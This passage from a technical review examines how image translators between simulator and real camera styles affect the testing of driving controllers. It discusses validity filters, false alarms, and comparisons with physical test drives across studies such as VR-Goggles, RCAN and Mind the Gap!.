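The exposure was probably unequal here too. If InterFuser drove every scenario once in each condition, there were 90 translated runs and 10 untranslated ones. At a rate of 3 collisions in 90 runs, ten runs would contain no collisions about 70 percent of the time, so their absence from the baseline is weak evidence of a difference. The red-light infractions are stronger evidence, because at their rate ten runs would contain none only about 6 percent of the time. That figure could be too low, however, if one awkwardly placed light caused many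 of the 25 infractions.

CARLA's variability further weakens the baseline. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA can behave differently when it runs the same configuration twice, so engineers need several runs to measure any effect. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

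A more specific reason to check the red-light failures is that the filter compares the outline of the pixels labelled as a traffic light, not their colour. If the translator turns a red light green or grey, the image still passes. Inpainting protected the lights in the training images, but the student can still repaint lights when it translates. LiDAR can't detect a light's colour, but it can detect a car that has vanished from the camera image, which might help explain why there were so few collisions. Comparing the colour of each light before and after translation would be easy, but Baresi and colleagues don't report doing so.

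### What distillation saves

The simulator paused while each frame was translated, so slow translation lengthened the test without delaying the steering. The Udacity times below are for DAVE-2, and the CARLA translation times cover all three camera views:

| Method | Udacity, per image | Udacity, whole run | CARLA, per step | CARLA, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | – | 15.7 min | – | 16.6 min |
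| Instruction editing | 894.7 ms | 76.9 min | 3.4 s | 150.7 min |
| Inpainting | 1,245.2 ms | 53.2 min | 8.4 s | 358.5 min |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2,172.6 ms | 74.1 min | 11.4 s | 474.5 min |
| Distilled CycleGAN | 12.3 ms | 16.0 min | 0.08 s | 19.9 min |

Instruction editing was the fastest diffusion method per image, but its runs in Udacity took the longest. The filter rejected about 48 percent of its images, and the model had to generate a replacement for each one.

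Excluding training, the distilled student network added only 2 percent to the time of a run in Udacity and 20 percent in CARLA. Training 36 students took more than 150 GPU hours, or about four hours each. Including the time to generate the training images, a student probably saves time overall in Udacity only after five to eight runs, but each was used for only four in this experiment, one per network. In CARLA, where a single diffusion run took between two and a half and eight hours, distillation saves time almost immediately.

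### Why did the least realistic method find the most failures?

Instruction editing accounted for 411 of the 600 failures, although human raters found it the least realistic of the three methods and the filter rejected its images most often. The difference between methods was largest for DAVE-2 in the least familiar conditions, where the car left the lane 66 times with instruction editing, 7 times with inpainting and 4 times with refinement.

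Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations. Unrealistic images may mislead a network even when the road has the right shape, and the instruction-edited images were also further from the training data. The reconstruction errors support the second explanation. They ranged from 0.074 to 0.218 for instruction editing but only from 0.067 to 0.078 for inpainting, so instruction editing's closest conditions were about as far from the training data as inpainting's furthest. At that distance, instruction editing caused 35 failures and inpainting caused 61. Instruction editing caused more failures than inpainting only in conditions much further from the training data.

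An autoencoder reconstructs a smeared road badly, but it also reconstructs a convincing dust storm badly if it has never trained on one. Either can produce a large distance, so a large distance doesn't show whether the failures were genuine.

The transformer's results are some reason to think that many of the edited roads were still drivable. In the least familiar instruction-edited conditions, the transformer failed 24 times, while each of the other networks failed at least 74 times. If the translator had regularly erased the road or bent it the wrong way, the transformer should have failed about as often as the others. This suggests that the images still contained most of the information needed for steering and that the convolutional networks couldn't use it. That would be a lack of robustness, though possibly one that only matters for images no camera would produce.

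Inpainting keeps the rendered road, so an inpainted night scene can show a road in full daylight between dark fields. The student may copy this, so DAVE-2's 7 departures could understate how badly it handles darkness, just as the 66 could overstate it.

### The human check on the filter

To test the filter, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and translated images and asked whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. The filter had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the other half. Over both this survey and the one on realism, the researchers kept 4,500 answers from 35 people, 25 of whom were personal contacts. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs:

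| | People judged it valid | People judged it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports an error rate of 3 percent, or 3 of all 87 pairs. But the controller only receives images that the filter has accepted, so the relevant rate is 3 of 51, or about 6 percent. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 16 percent. People also disagreed about three more accepted pairs, and the rate would be 11 percent if all of those were invalid.

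The filter made more mistakes when rejecting pairs than when accepting them. People judged 16 of the 36 rejected pairs (44 percent) to be valid. Baresi and colleagues treat these mistakes mainly as lost time. They could also bias the test if the filter tends to reject valid pairs in which the road is hard to segment, for example because of darkness or dust.

In a 2,000-step run, 6 percent would be about 118 invalid frames. Their effect depends on how they are spread out. In the simple lane-keeping model, a bias in a single frame barely moved the car, but a bias in 70 consecutive frames moved it by 38 cm. So 118 isolated errors in random directions would hardly matter, but the invalid frames will probably come in long stretches, such as a whole bend, because neighbouring frames look alike.

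The 6 percent may not apply to the driving runs at all, for several reasons:

- The raters judged images from the diffusion models, but the controllers received images from the distilled students, which nobody rated.
- The sample gave each method equal weight. If all three invalid pairs came from instruction editing, its error rate would be at least 17 percent.
- People judged the road's shape and direction, not its exact position. Baresi and colleagues also set the filter's threshold with images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. A 7-metre-wide road that shifts sideways by 0.35 m might therefore pass both checks.
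- When a diffusion image fails the filter, the model can generate another. A CycleGAN produces the same image again, and the paper doesn't explain what the controller receives in that case.

The raters also judged randomly chosen pairs, while a failure list contains the images that a network got wrong, which are more likely to be damaged. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for single images in *DILLEMA*. They used diffusion models to alter ImageNet photographs, for example by changing a bird's colour, and ran image classifiers on the results. People judged 99.7 percent of 300 random images valid, but only 82.7 percent of 100 images that a classifier had got wrong.

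The two figures are hard to reconcile. The classifier got 53 percent of all the generated images wrong. If 17.3 percent of those were invalid, about 9 percent of all the images should have been invalid, which would be about 28 in the random sample. People found only one there. The researchers used two types of question, which may explain part of the difference. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, but its direction is as expected.

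*DILLEMA* also includes a small check on driving images. People agreed that translation had kept the road in almost all of them, but had kept pedestrians in only 11 of 13. A segmentation network's error rate on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points after translation, but some of those errors may have occurred because the pedestrian was no longer there.

A filter that combines several image-comparison scores could help. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that does this, with people labelling selected images as it learns. This improved average accuracy by at least 12.9 percent over methods that rely on a single score. Engineers would still need to include the kinds of damage that matter for their controller, such as a shifted lane or a traffic light of the wrong colour.

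### How to test whether a new failure is an artifact

A false alarm has a cost beyond the wasted run. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, it directs engineers towards faults in the simulator instead of defects in the driving system. Five tests could help to identify failures that the translator caused, and researchers have only partly tried them:

| Test | Result that suggests an artifact | Tried so far |
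|---|---|---|
| Translate again with new random seeds | The failure appears with only some seeds | On single images in *DILLEMA* |
| Use a second translator | The failure appears with only one translator | Partly: three methods ran on the same track, without matching individual failures |
| Restore the original road pixels | The failure disappears | Only in the images used to train the inpainting students |
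| Translate an easy road | The controller fails there too | Not on a separate easy road |
| Have people inspect the frames before the failure | People can't tell where the road goes | On single misclassified images in *DILLEMA* |

A distilled student has no random seed to change during a run, so engineers would have to train new students on freshly generated images, at about four GPU hours each, or rerun the failing stretch with the diffusion model itself. Rerunning takes less compute for a handful of failures, but the flicker could itself cause failures.

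The results for single images suggest that seeds matter. In *DILLEMA*, Baresi and colleagues made five versions of each photograph. All five caused errors for 33 percent of the photographs, none did for 25 percent, and only some did for the remaining 42 percent. The text description could also change between versions, so the seed alone may have a smaller effect than these figures imply. A failure that occurs with every seed is more credible, but it could still come from a consistent translation error, such as always widening the road.

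For the second translator, the published data allow a rough check. In the least familiar conditions, DAVE-2 failed in 33 sectors with instruction editing, 5 with inpainting and 2 with refinement. At least 26 sectors therefore produced failures only with instruction editing, even if the other two methods' seven failures were all in different sectors and all among the 33. Those failures may not be artifacts, because the inpainted road was probably easier to drive on. Agreement between translators wouldn't prove that a failure is real either, since all three students were CycleGANs and may share some faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a similar risk, that a search that evaluates each test in only one simulator can end up collecting flaky tests.

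Engineers can easily restore the road pixels because the simulator supplies an exact mask. They paste the rendered road into each translated frame and rerun the scenario. If the car now passes, the translated road caused the failure, but the engineers still have to find out whether the translator damaged the road or only made it look dark or dusty, as intended. If the car still fails, the cause may be the translated surroundings or the visible seam around the pasted road. Pasting the translated road into the original surroundings creates the same seam, so comparing the two versions helps to rule out the seam as the cause.

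A control test on an easy road, translated into the new style, shows whether the network can drive in that style at all. The sunny, summer and afternoon conditions are a rough substitute for this test, since they should not have been much harder than the training images. The networks still failed 69 times in the 36 runs under these conditions. Some of these failures may have occurred on bends that were difficult anyway, so the control test needs a road that the network normally drives without trouble.

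A controller that fails even on an easy translated road may still have a real weakness, since a network that has never trained on dark images might be unable to drive at night anywhere. This can be checked in the Udacity simulator, which can render night itself. If DAVE-2 can drive the track in simulated night but not in translated night, darkness alone doesn't explain the failure. Baresi and colleagues probably have the data for this comparison, but they report results for the simulator's conditions only as a combined total.

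## Translating real frames into simulator style

Real-to-sim translation redraws real camera frames in simulator style, which helps controllers that learned to drive in simulation. Engineers can install the translator on the vehicle, between the camera and the controller, so that the controller receives images that resemble its training images. They can also use it to analyse failures. If a controller left a real road, they can replay the recorded frames in simulator style and check whether it still steers wrongly. If it doesn't, the look of the real images probably caused the error.

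This analysis makes sense only if the controller that failed was trained in the simulator. The translated frames, rather than the real ones, would be unfamiliar to a controller trained on real footage. Engineers could instead test a simulator-trained copy of the network on them, but a pass would only show that a differently trained network can handle the scene.

"Real-to-sim" often covers more than translating frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues use it for any method that builds or calibrates simulated content from real-world information. They count 97 of their 235 studies as real-to-sim and another 43 as working in both directions, but with such a broad definition, these counts are a poor measure of how common frame translation is.

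### Less to invent, more to lose

A rendered road usually contains less detail than a photograph of one, so a real-to-sim translator can mostly leave out the cracks, grain and reflections that a sim-to-real translator has to invent. *Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2018), which describes an early real-to-sim system, argues that the virtual image is closer to the minimum information needed to predict the driving command. Samak and colleagues give a similar reason for the direction of their diffusion translator.

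A simulator-style image can contain only what the simulator draws. Suppose $r_1$ is a real frame with a clear lane line, $r_2$ is the same view with glare across the line, and the simulator never renders glare. A real-to-sim translator $B$ may turn both into the same image. Then $C(B(r_1)) = C(B(r_2))$ for every controller $C$. This is useful on the road if $B$ draws the line in the right place, but tests on the translated frames alone cannot show whether glare makes the controller fail.

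### VR-Goggles and consistent frames

The best-known systems date from 2018. Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2018), in *VR-Goggles for Robots*, started from CycleGAN and added a loss to reduce flicker. Translators usually shrink the image inside the network by some factor $K$, such as 4. If the input moves by a multiple of $K$ pixels, the output moves with it. If the input moves by one or two pixels, as it constantly does on a moving robot, the network may draw quite different details. The shift loss penalises this:

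$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{r,i,j}\,\lVert S_{ij}(B(r)) - B(S_{ij}(r))\rVert_2^2.$$

$S_{ij}$ moves an image $i$ pixels sideways and $j$ pixels vertically, where $i$ and $j$ are drawn at random from 1 to $K-1$. Translating an image's style and then shifting it should give the same result as shifting it first. The loss uses only single images, so it doesn't require collecting video or measuring motion between frames.

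The shift loss does not check whether the content is right. A translator that moved every lane line 11 pixels to the right would have a shift loss of almost zero, because the line would be 11 pixels off in both versions. When the simulator supplies labels, Zhang and colleagues add a semantic loss, which compares a segmentation network's output before and after translation. They trained that network on simulator images, so its labels for real frames are only approximate.

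For a numerical test, they used CARLA for both sides and let hard rain stand in for the real world. These are the percentages of successful drives for a controller trained in three other weather conditions:

| Task | Training weather | Rain, no translator | Rain, CycleGAN | Rain, VR-Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 97.3 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 100 |
| One turn | 85.3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | 76.0 |
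| Navigation | 84.0 | 0 | 42.7 | 61.3 |
| Navigation with moving traffic | 74.7 | 0 | 34.7 | 56.0 |

This is also a good test of translation as an analysis tool, because the cause of the failures is known. The controller completed 84 percent of the drives in familiar weather, so it could navigate. Assuming that the rain changed only the images, their appearance explains why it completed none in the rain. Translation raised the success rate to 61 percent, which correctly suggested that appearance was the problem. But an engineer who blamed the controller for every remaining failure would often be wrong, because many of those drives would have succeeded with a perfect translation.

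The physical test took place in an office, where a small wheeled robot had to find and approach chairs. Its controller had learned this in a simulated office. The robot never succeeded on raw camera images, and stood still or turned on the spot with a chair in view. It succeeded 60 percent of the time with CycleGAN and every time with the shift loss added. Zhang and colleagues attribute the CycleGAN failures to inconsistent frames. They report percentages but not the number of runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. For driving at night on a real street, they show two example sequences but report no success rates.

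Each new place needs about 2,000 images and its own translator, while the controller stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also trained a new translator for a different type of chair. Making an unfamiliar chair look familiar is useful for operating a robot, but it is a concern in failure analysis because it removes a difference that could have caused the failure.

### RCAN and the plain simulated style

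James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, trained their translator, a randomised-to-canonical adaptation network (RCAN), without any real images. Their simulator rendered each scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a plain, fixed "canonical" style. The translator learned to turn the random version into the canonical one. If the random versions vary enough, it should also be able to translate a real photograph, which would look like one more variation.

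The training loss compares the translator's output with the plain rendering, and also checks a predicted segmentation map and depth map. An adversarial loss keeps the images sharp. The input and the plain rendering show the same scene from the same position, so the loss rises if the translator moves an object. CycleGAN's round trip can miss that change. These losses apply only to simulated images, so no loss checks the translator's output on real ones.

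The designers also decide what the translation should keep. The translator learns to remove anything missing from the plain style. James and colleagues gave the robot arm, tray and background uniform colours but kept the objects' textures. They fixed the light source, so the translator had to redraw the shadows to match it. A lane-keeping version would need similar decisions about cracks, puddles and glare.

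They tested RCAN on robot arms that picked up unfamiliar objects, with 102 attempts per robot:

| Training in simulation | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | After 5,000 real practice grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain images, no translator | 99% | 21% | 30% |
| Randomised images, no translator | 98% | 33–37% | 77–85% |
| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% |

For comparison, a controller trained on 580,000 real grasps succeeded 87 percent of the time. All the methods looked almost perfect in simulation, although their real success rates ranged from 21 to 70 percent.

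RCAN's mistakes also changed how the robot behaved. The translated images contained artifacts around the gripper, and the objects were small, so the controller often failed to detect whether it was holding anything and seldom opened the gripper to try again. It regained this ability after real-world practice. James and colleagues attribute this to the controller also receiving the original camera image, which it could learn to rely on where the translation was poor. Giving the controller both images is a sensible safeguard on a working robot, but it would defeat the purpose of a failure analysis, because the controller could still be reacting to the untranslated image.

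*Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (Xie et al., 2022) adapted the idea to off-road driving. Its translator produces segmentation and depth maps, and was again trained without real images. These maps discard even more information. For example, a segmentation map omits glare unless glare has its own class.

### Training translation and steering together

*Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, by researchers at the driving company Wayve, describes a system that learned translation in both directions and steering at the same time. It uses UNIT's design, with an encoder for each domain and a shared code between them. The controller reads the code instead of a finished image. If $E_s$ and $E_r$ are the encoders for simulated and real frames, $G_r$ is the decoder that draws real-style images and $y$ is the simulated autopilot's steering, the two steering losses are

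$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} = |C(E_s(s)) - y|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc control}} = |C(E_s(s)) - C(E_r(G_r(E_s(s))))|.$$

The first loss term trains the controller to steer. The second trains it to give the same steering after the frame has been redrawn in real style. Both terms also train the encoders, so the code they produce has to keep the information the controller needs. On the road, the controller steers from the encoded real frame, $C(E_r(r))$.

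The team used about 60,000 simulated frames with steering labels and 58,000 real frames without them. They tested the car at 10 km/h on a private 250-metre country road and counted how often the safety driver had to intervene. The steering errors in this table are averages over recorded real frames, on a scale where full lock is 1:

| Method | Steering error | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|
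| Always drive straight | 0.019 | 23 |
| Simulator-trained controller, no translation | 0.265 | 9 |
| Same controller with a separate real-to-sim translator | 0.261 | 10 |
| Controller trained on sim-to-real translations | 0.059 | 28 |
| Matching internal features instead of images | 0.032 | 15 |
| Joint translation and steering | 0.081 | No intervention in 3 km |

The separate real-to-sim translator did worse than keeping the wheel straight. The sim-to-real baseline drove further between interventions, which counts against the idea that real-to-sim is always the easier direction. However, that baseline used its translator only during training, where an occasional bad image does less harm than on the road. The team stopped the weaker methods after one lap, so small differences such as 9 versus 10 metres aren't meaningful. The joint model's 3 km without an intervention is a much clearer result,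 although it comes from one short road at low speed.

Ranking the models by steering error would have put the wrong one first. Always driving straight had the lowest error because most recorded frames needed almost no steering. Even when the researchers gave bends and straights equal weight, the joint model had a higher error than the sim-to-real baseline, at 0.087 against 0.045. Their component tests are therefore also limited evidence of how well each version drives. Error on real frames rose by about half when they stopped the steering losses from shaping the translator, but they did not test that version's driving.

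The researchers then drove on side streets in Cambridge, England, in sun, cloud and rain, choosing times with no other traffic. They report, without giving counts for these drives, that the car could typically drive if and only if the translation succeeded. When the translator turned a car into footpath, the safety driver had to take over.

A jointly trained translator is a poor choice for independent failure analysis, because the controller's training has shaped what information the translator keeps. The translated pictures help people inspect the system, but the controller acts on the latent code, so a good picture doesn't prove that the controller received the right information.

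### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) developed the most similar recent system, a low-cost indoor robot. They trained an encoder and decoder on 45,225 simulated images, then froze the decoder and retrained the encoder on 4,556 real images, so that real views came out in simulator style. As in the Wayve system, the controller reads the encoder's output, which here is only 32 numbers. It chooses between forward, left, right and stop.

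The version that used image translation chose correctly for 90.9 percent of 186 real images, while a simulator-only version scored below 35 percent. A version trained only on real images reached 67.2 percent, but its classifier had only those 186 labelled images, split between training and testing. The classifier in the translation version had also trained on 18,500 variations of real images, so translation alone doesn't explain the difference.

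Díez and Aznar see the blurriness of their translations as an advantage, because it removes wall and floor textures while keeping the shape of the corridor. But when they changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the test images, accuracy fell to 66.1 percent on one set and 59.1 percent on another, while the real-only version stayed above 80 percent. Removing texture evidently didn't make the controller robust to changes in lighting. On a road, the same blurring could also remove a thin or faded lane line.

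Other successors don't redraw the camera image. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) deals with driving policies trained on a simulator's exact bird's-eye view, which no real sensor can supply. Its deployed system builds a similar view from real sensor data and handles differences in vehicle dynamics separately. In *Real-is-Sim* (2025), a simulated copy of the scene runs alongside a real robot, and camera images continually correct it. The controller acts on the copy, so it can't respond to an object missing from the copy, even if the camera shows that object clearly.

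Two recent methods could be more useful for analysing failures. *X-Sim* (2025) pairs real images from robot runs, including failed ones, with simulated views of the same movements. It uses these pairs to train the controller to treat both images alike, but engineers could also check a translation against them. *Cam2Sim* rebuilds a recorded drive as a CARLA scenario, including the street map and parked cars. CARLA can then render the scene in its own style without a translator, and the controller can steer a new course instead of only reacting to recorded frames. However, the rebuilt scene may still lack details from the recording, such as a patch of glare.

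### A patch of glare, on the road and in the analysis

Suppose a simulator-trained car, driving on untranslated camera frames, drifts out of its lane on a bend where low sun whitens three metres of the lane line. Engineers then translate the recorded frames into simulator style. The simulator's roads have unbroken lines and no glare, so adversarial training pushes the translator to remove the bright patch and continue the line. It might instead fill the patch with plain asphalt or draw a second line along the edge of the glare.

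The meaning of each result depends on whether the translator $B$ is part of the system under test. If the car drives with the translator installed, the system is $C(B(r))$, and a mistake by $B$ counts as a system error just as a mistake by $C$ does. If the car drives on raw images, the system is $C(r)$, and $C(B(r))$ is only a measurement of its behavior, which may be wrong.

| The translator draws | Translator installed on the car | Translator used only for analysis |
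|---|---|---|
| The line in its correct place | The car probably stays in its lane | The error disappears, and the engineers correctly blame appearance but may overlook the glare |
| Plain asphalt | The car may drift, which is a genuine failure | The error may remain, and the engineers wrongly rule out appearance |
| A second line | The car may follow it, which is a genuine failure | The engineers may blame the controller for an error that the translator caused |

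The first row can mislead even when the translation is good, because "appearance" covers both the general look of real images and a particular condition such as glare. A team that stops there might retrain the controller on more realistic textures and leave the glare problem unsolved. To separate the two, the team can translate frames of the same bend recorded on a dull day, then add the bright patch to the translated images. If the controller steers well without the patch and badly with it, glare is the likely cause. The team should also try a harmless bright patch beside the road to check whether the controller reacts to any pasted shape.

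Even when the translator draws the line correctly, it is partly guessing. At roadworks, the line hidden by glare might end or shift sideways, and a translator trained on unbroken lines could continue it straight ahead. A car with the translator installed would then follow a line that doesn't exist, which would be a failure even though the controller steered correctly for the image it received.

The car's response to steering needs its own check. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends identifying the type of gap between simulation and reality before changing anything. For dynamics, it suggests sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. If the real car turns less sharply than the simulated one, it may leave the bend even when the controller reads every frame correctly.

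Translation delay matters only when the controller uses the translated images. VR-Goggles ran at 13 control cycles per second on the robot's small computer. At 30 km/h, a car would travel about 0.64 m in each cycle. An analyst can wait as long as necessary for a better translation, and can use the translator on a physical car only for measurement, without passing its images to the controller.

An installed translator $B$ is also awkward to test in simulation. Simulator frames are already in the target style, so feeding them straight to the controller leaves $B$ out of the test. Engineers could make the frames look real with a sim-to-real translator $T$, then convert them back with $B$. But if $T$ and $B$ come from the same CycleGAN, $B$ can undo $T$'s mistakes, so the run could pass even if $B$ would fail on a real photograph. Training $T$ separately reduces this risk. Using real recordings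 avoids it, but the controller's actions then cannot affect later frames.

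## Comparing translated tests with physical driving

When a simulated failure disappears after translation, engineers need to drive the physical car to find out whether the failure was a false alarm. Several research teams have used both a translator and a physical car, but mostly for separate purposes. *Mind the Gap!*, for example, tested a 1:16 scale model car and its digital twin under the same conditions. It also trained a CycleGAN, but used it only to work out where the physical car was on the road.

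### Translation as a measuring instrument

A simulator gives the car's exact cross-track error. The physical car recorded only camera images, steering and throttle, so Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate its sideways position from the images. They drove the simulated car along five fixed lines, from one edge of the road to the other, and collected 5,362 images with exact positions. They used CycleGAN to redraw these in the style of the real camera and trained the network on the results. The network could then estimate the car's position from real camera images during the physical runs.

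To check the estimates, the researchers placed the real car on the same five lines by hand and took 6,638 images. The average error was 2.34 cm on a road 52 cm wide. This is also fairly good evidence that CycleGAN did not regularly move the road sideways. If it had, the simulator's positions would not have matched the translated images, and the network would have made the same mistake on real ones. Scaled up to a 7-metre road, however, the error is about 0.3 m, not much less than the 0.4 m shift that changed a verdict in the simple lane-keeping model.

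The check covered only a stationary car on lines that the network had trained on, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the position estimate is when a car is sliding off the road at an angle. This limitation probably had little effect on the verdicts, because in 191 of the 206 physical failures with corrupted images, the car left the track for good, which is obvious without a position estimate.

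### Which failures carried over

The researchers trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch twice each, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 physical laps. All six resulting networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the road. To make them fail, the researchers altered the camera images during the drive, using 19 corruptions at five strengths each. One of these was fog, which was added digitally even for the physical car.

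| Corruption | Runs per environment | Passes in simulation | Passes on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are similar, but changes in brightness, contrast and colour caused far more failures on the physical car, while reduced resolution caused slightly fewer.

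The paper concludes that nearly 60 percent of the test conditions carry over from simulation to reality. It bases that figure on severity scores rather than pass or fail verdicts. A pass scores 0, and a failure scores up to 15, depending on whether the car recovered and in which fifth of the track it left the road. Two passes therefore count as a match, but two failures in different fifths of the track don't.

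Combining two of the paper's tables gives an approximate comparison of the verdicts:

| | Physical pass | Physical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated failure | About 18 | About 181 |

The second row is approximate because the two tables' counts of simulated passes differ by two. By these counts, the verdicts agreed in about 85 percent of conditions. About 59 percent would agree by chance, since most runs failed in both environments. Of the roughly 181 shared failures, about 104 also had the same severity, meaning the car left the road in the same fifth of the track and recovered in both runs or in neither.

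Only about 9 percent of the simulated failures were false alarms, but 29 percent of the simulated passes failed on the physical car. This is plausible because the networks in the simulator had trained on simulator images, so the rendering matched their training data. A translator that only removed false alarms would therefore have corrected few results. Revealing the 25 missed failures would have been more useful, but the simulated runs didn't use the translator, so the study doesn't show whether translated images would have revealed them, or that failures found with translated images transfer to a real car.

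The remaining 72 of the study's 642 runs used adversarial attacks. The attacker computes a pattern from a network's training images and adds it to every frame to push the steering to one side. False alarms were more common in these runs. The attacks caused 32 failures in 36 simulated runs and 22 in 36 physical ones. All eight of Chauffeur's simulated failures and two of Epoch's did not recur on the physical car, and no new failures appeared. Severity matched in 20 of the 36 pairs, but Chauffeur's four matches were all cases where it passed both tests.

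Stocco and colleagues think the noise and variety of real images make the attacks less effective. But the simulated and physical networks were trained on different images, so the attack patterns also differed.

The study also suggests using a network's uncertainty to decide which simulated passes to repeat on the car. The researchers estimated this uncertainty by repeating each network's predictions with random parts of the network switched off. If they had physically tested only the 42 of 86 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have found 21 of the 25 missed failures. They chose the cut-off on the same runs, so it may work less well on new ones. When engineers can't repeat every failure that disappears after translation, they could try ranking those failures by uncertainty too.

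### Translating the real drive instead

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* began by asking whether simulated images could stand in for real ones. It paired real and simulated sequences if a network steered similarly on both, so the paired images could look quite different. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the work with more closely matched pairs. They drove the model car by hand through 31 sequences, totaling 7,906 frames, and used CycleGAN to redraw every frame in simulator style. They then compared the steering errors of two networks on the real and translated frames.

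| Pairs | Network | Trained on | Sequences with significantly different errors, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames and their translations | Autumn | Simulated images | 5 |
| Real frames and their translations | Chauffeur | Simulated images | 10 |
| Real frames and their translations | Autumn | Real images | 14 |
| Real frames and their translations | Chauffeur | Real images | 7 |
| Original pairing by steering | Autumn | Real images | 30 |
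| Original pairing by steering | Chauffeur | Real images | 24 |

With the original pairing, the difference was large in 30 sequences for Autumn and 13 for Chauffeur, but it was never large with translation. The paper describes the differences as negligible in 55 to 84 percent of sequences, depending on the network, but those are the percentages of sequences without a significant difference. Some of these sequences had small rather than negligible effects, and many of the statistical tests had little power to detect a difference.

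The comparison also overstates what translation adds, because the original pairs came from a different set of recordings. A simpler measure, the share of sequences in which the average errors in a pair differed by less than 2.5 degrees, gave mixed results. For Autumn trained on real images, that share was 39 percent for the translated sequences and 74 percent for the original ones.

A more basic limit is that a translated real frame keeps the original's road, camera position and obstacles, any of which the simulator may get wrong. Similar errors on real frames and their translations are evidence that this CycleGAN preserved what the networks needed, but they don't show that the simulator's own frames would produce the same errors.

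The second half of the replication examines a result that matters for replays, that small errors on fixed images often went with failures in driving. Stocco and colleagues suspected that averaging over a whole run had diluted the error, so they looked only at the three seconds (63 frames) before the car left the road. For each frame, they took the correct steering angle from the most similar labelled training image from the same part of the track. They counted an average error of more than 2.5 degrees as a failure of the network.

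For each trained network, the researchers used 18 failed laps with corrupted images and 18 failure-free scenarios taken from a single normal lap. In the simulator, the two kinds of test agreed in 34 of 36 cases for Autumn and in all 36 for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 30 cases for Autumn and 29 for Chauffeur. Most of the physical disagreements came from the two normal laps, where the networks sometimes steered differently from the human driver but stayed on the road. When the researchers averaged over whole simulated runs instead, the image test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

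Anyone who replays a failed run through a translator should probably score the last few seconds separately. Physical driving is still necessary, because engineers can only pick out the last three seconds once a run has failed. The experiment also compared heavily corrupted runs with normal driving, and these are easier to tell apart than a narrow pass and a narrow failure.

### A translator in the loop on a copy of a test track

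Pahk and colleagues put an image translator, DCLGAN, in the driving loop. They rebuilt a Korean high-speed test circuit in CARLA and ran their lane-keeping software on it with and without the translator. The software finds the lane lines with a segmentation network and calculates the steering from the middle of the lane. CARLA paused the simulation until it received each command, so translation time didn't affect the driving.

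The car failed to complete two of its laps without the translator and completed every lap with it. The paper gives the success rate without translation as 71.4 percent in one place and 80 percent in another. The translator made the most difference on the two sharp bends, and on one of them it reduced the average north–south error from 1.45 to 1.00 m. On gentle bends, the car drove almost identically with and without it.

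These errors are distances from the centre of the road. They show that the simulated car stayed closer to the centre with translated images, but not whether it drove more like the real car. The researchers also collected GPS data from the real car, but the published errors don't compare the simulated paths with its track.

Another test started the car 0.9 to 1.5 m to one side of the lane's centre. The car returned to the lane from four of ten starting positions without the translator and from seven with it. The abstract describes this recovery as as good as in reality, but the results include no physical recovery runs. Without that comparison, the three failures that disappeared with translation could be false alarms or real failures that the translator hid.

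*Two is Better Than One*, by Biagiola and colleagues, combined the failure predictions of two simulators, called "digital siblings", and checked them against the digital twin with translated images, so its reference wasn't a physical car either. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 review of 235 studies that a benefit from combining simulators doesn't show that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical tests.

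### How often research reaches the verdict

That review makes it possible to see how unusual a comparison of verdicts is. The researchers sorted the measurements that the 235 studies reported into families, and a study could count in several:

| What the study measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor images or perception, such as detection accuracy | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
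| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |
| No metric reported | 23 |

Most of the studies with safety outcomes reported collision rates. *Mind the Gap!* is one of the eight that gave a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Nine studies covered at least three of the first four families, and three covered all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how many studies trace a difference in the images to a changed verdict.

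Image translation is rarer than physical driving in the research. In a review of peer-reviewed work listed in one database by May 2026, which leaves out theses and preprints, 50 studies used a reference that involved physical experiments and had a real scene, real sensing and real control. Of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the reality gap, 14 used diffusion models and 12 used GANs. Some of the diffusion models generated traffic scenarios or trajectories instead of images, so at most 26 studies, or about 15 percent, used either kind of model to translate images.

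### One street, driven raw, translated and for real

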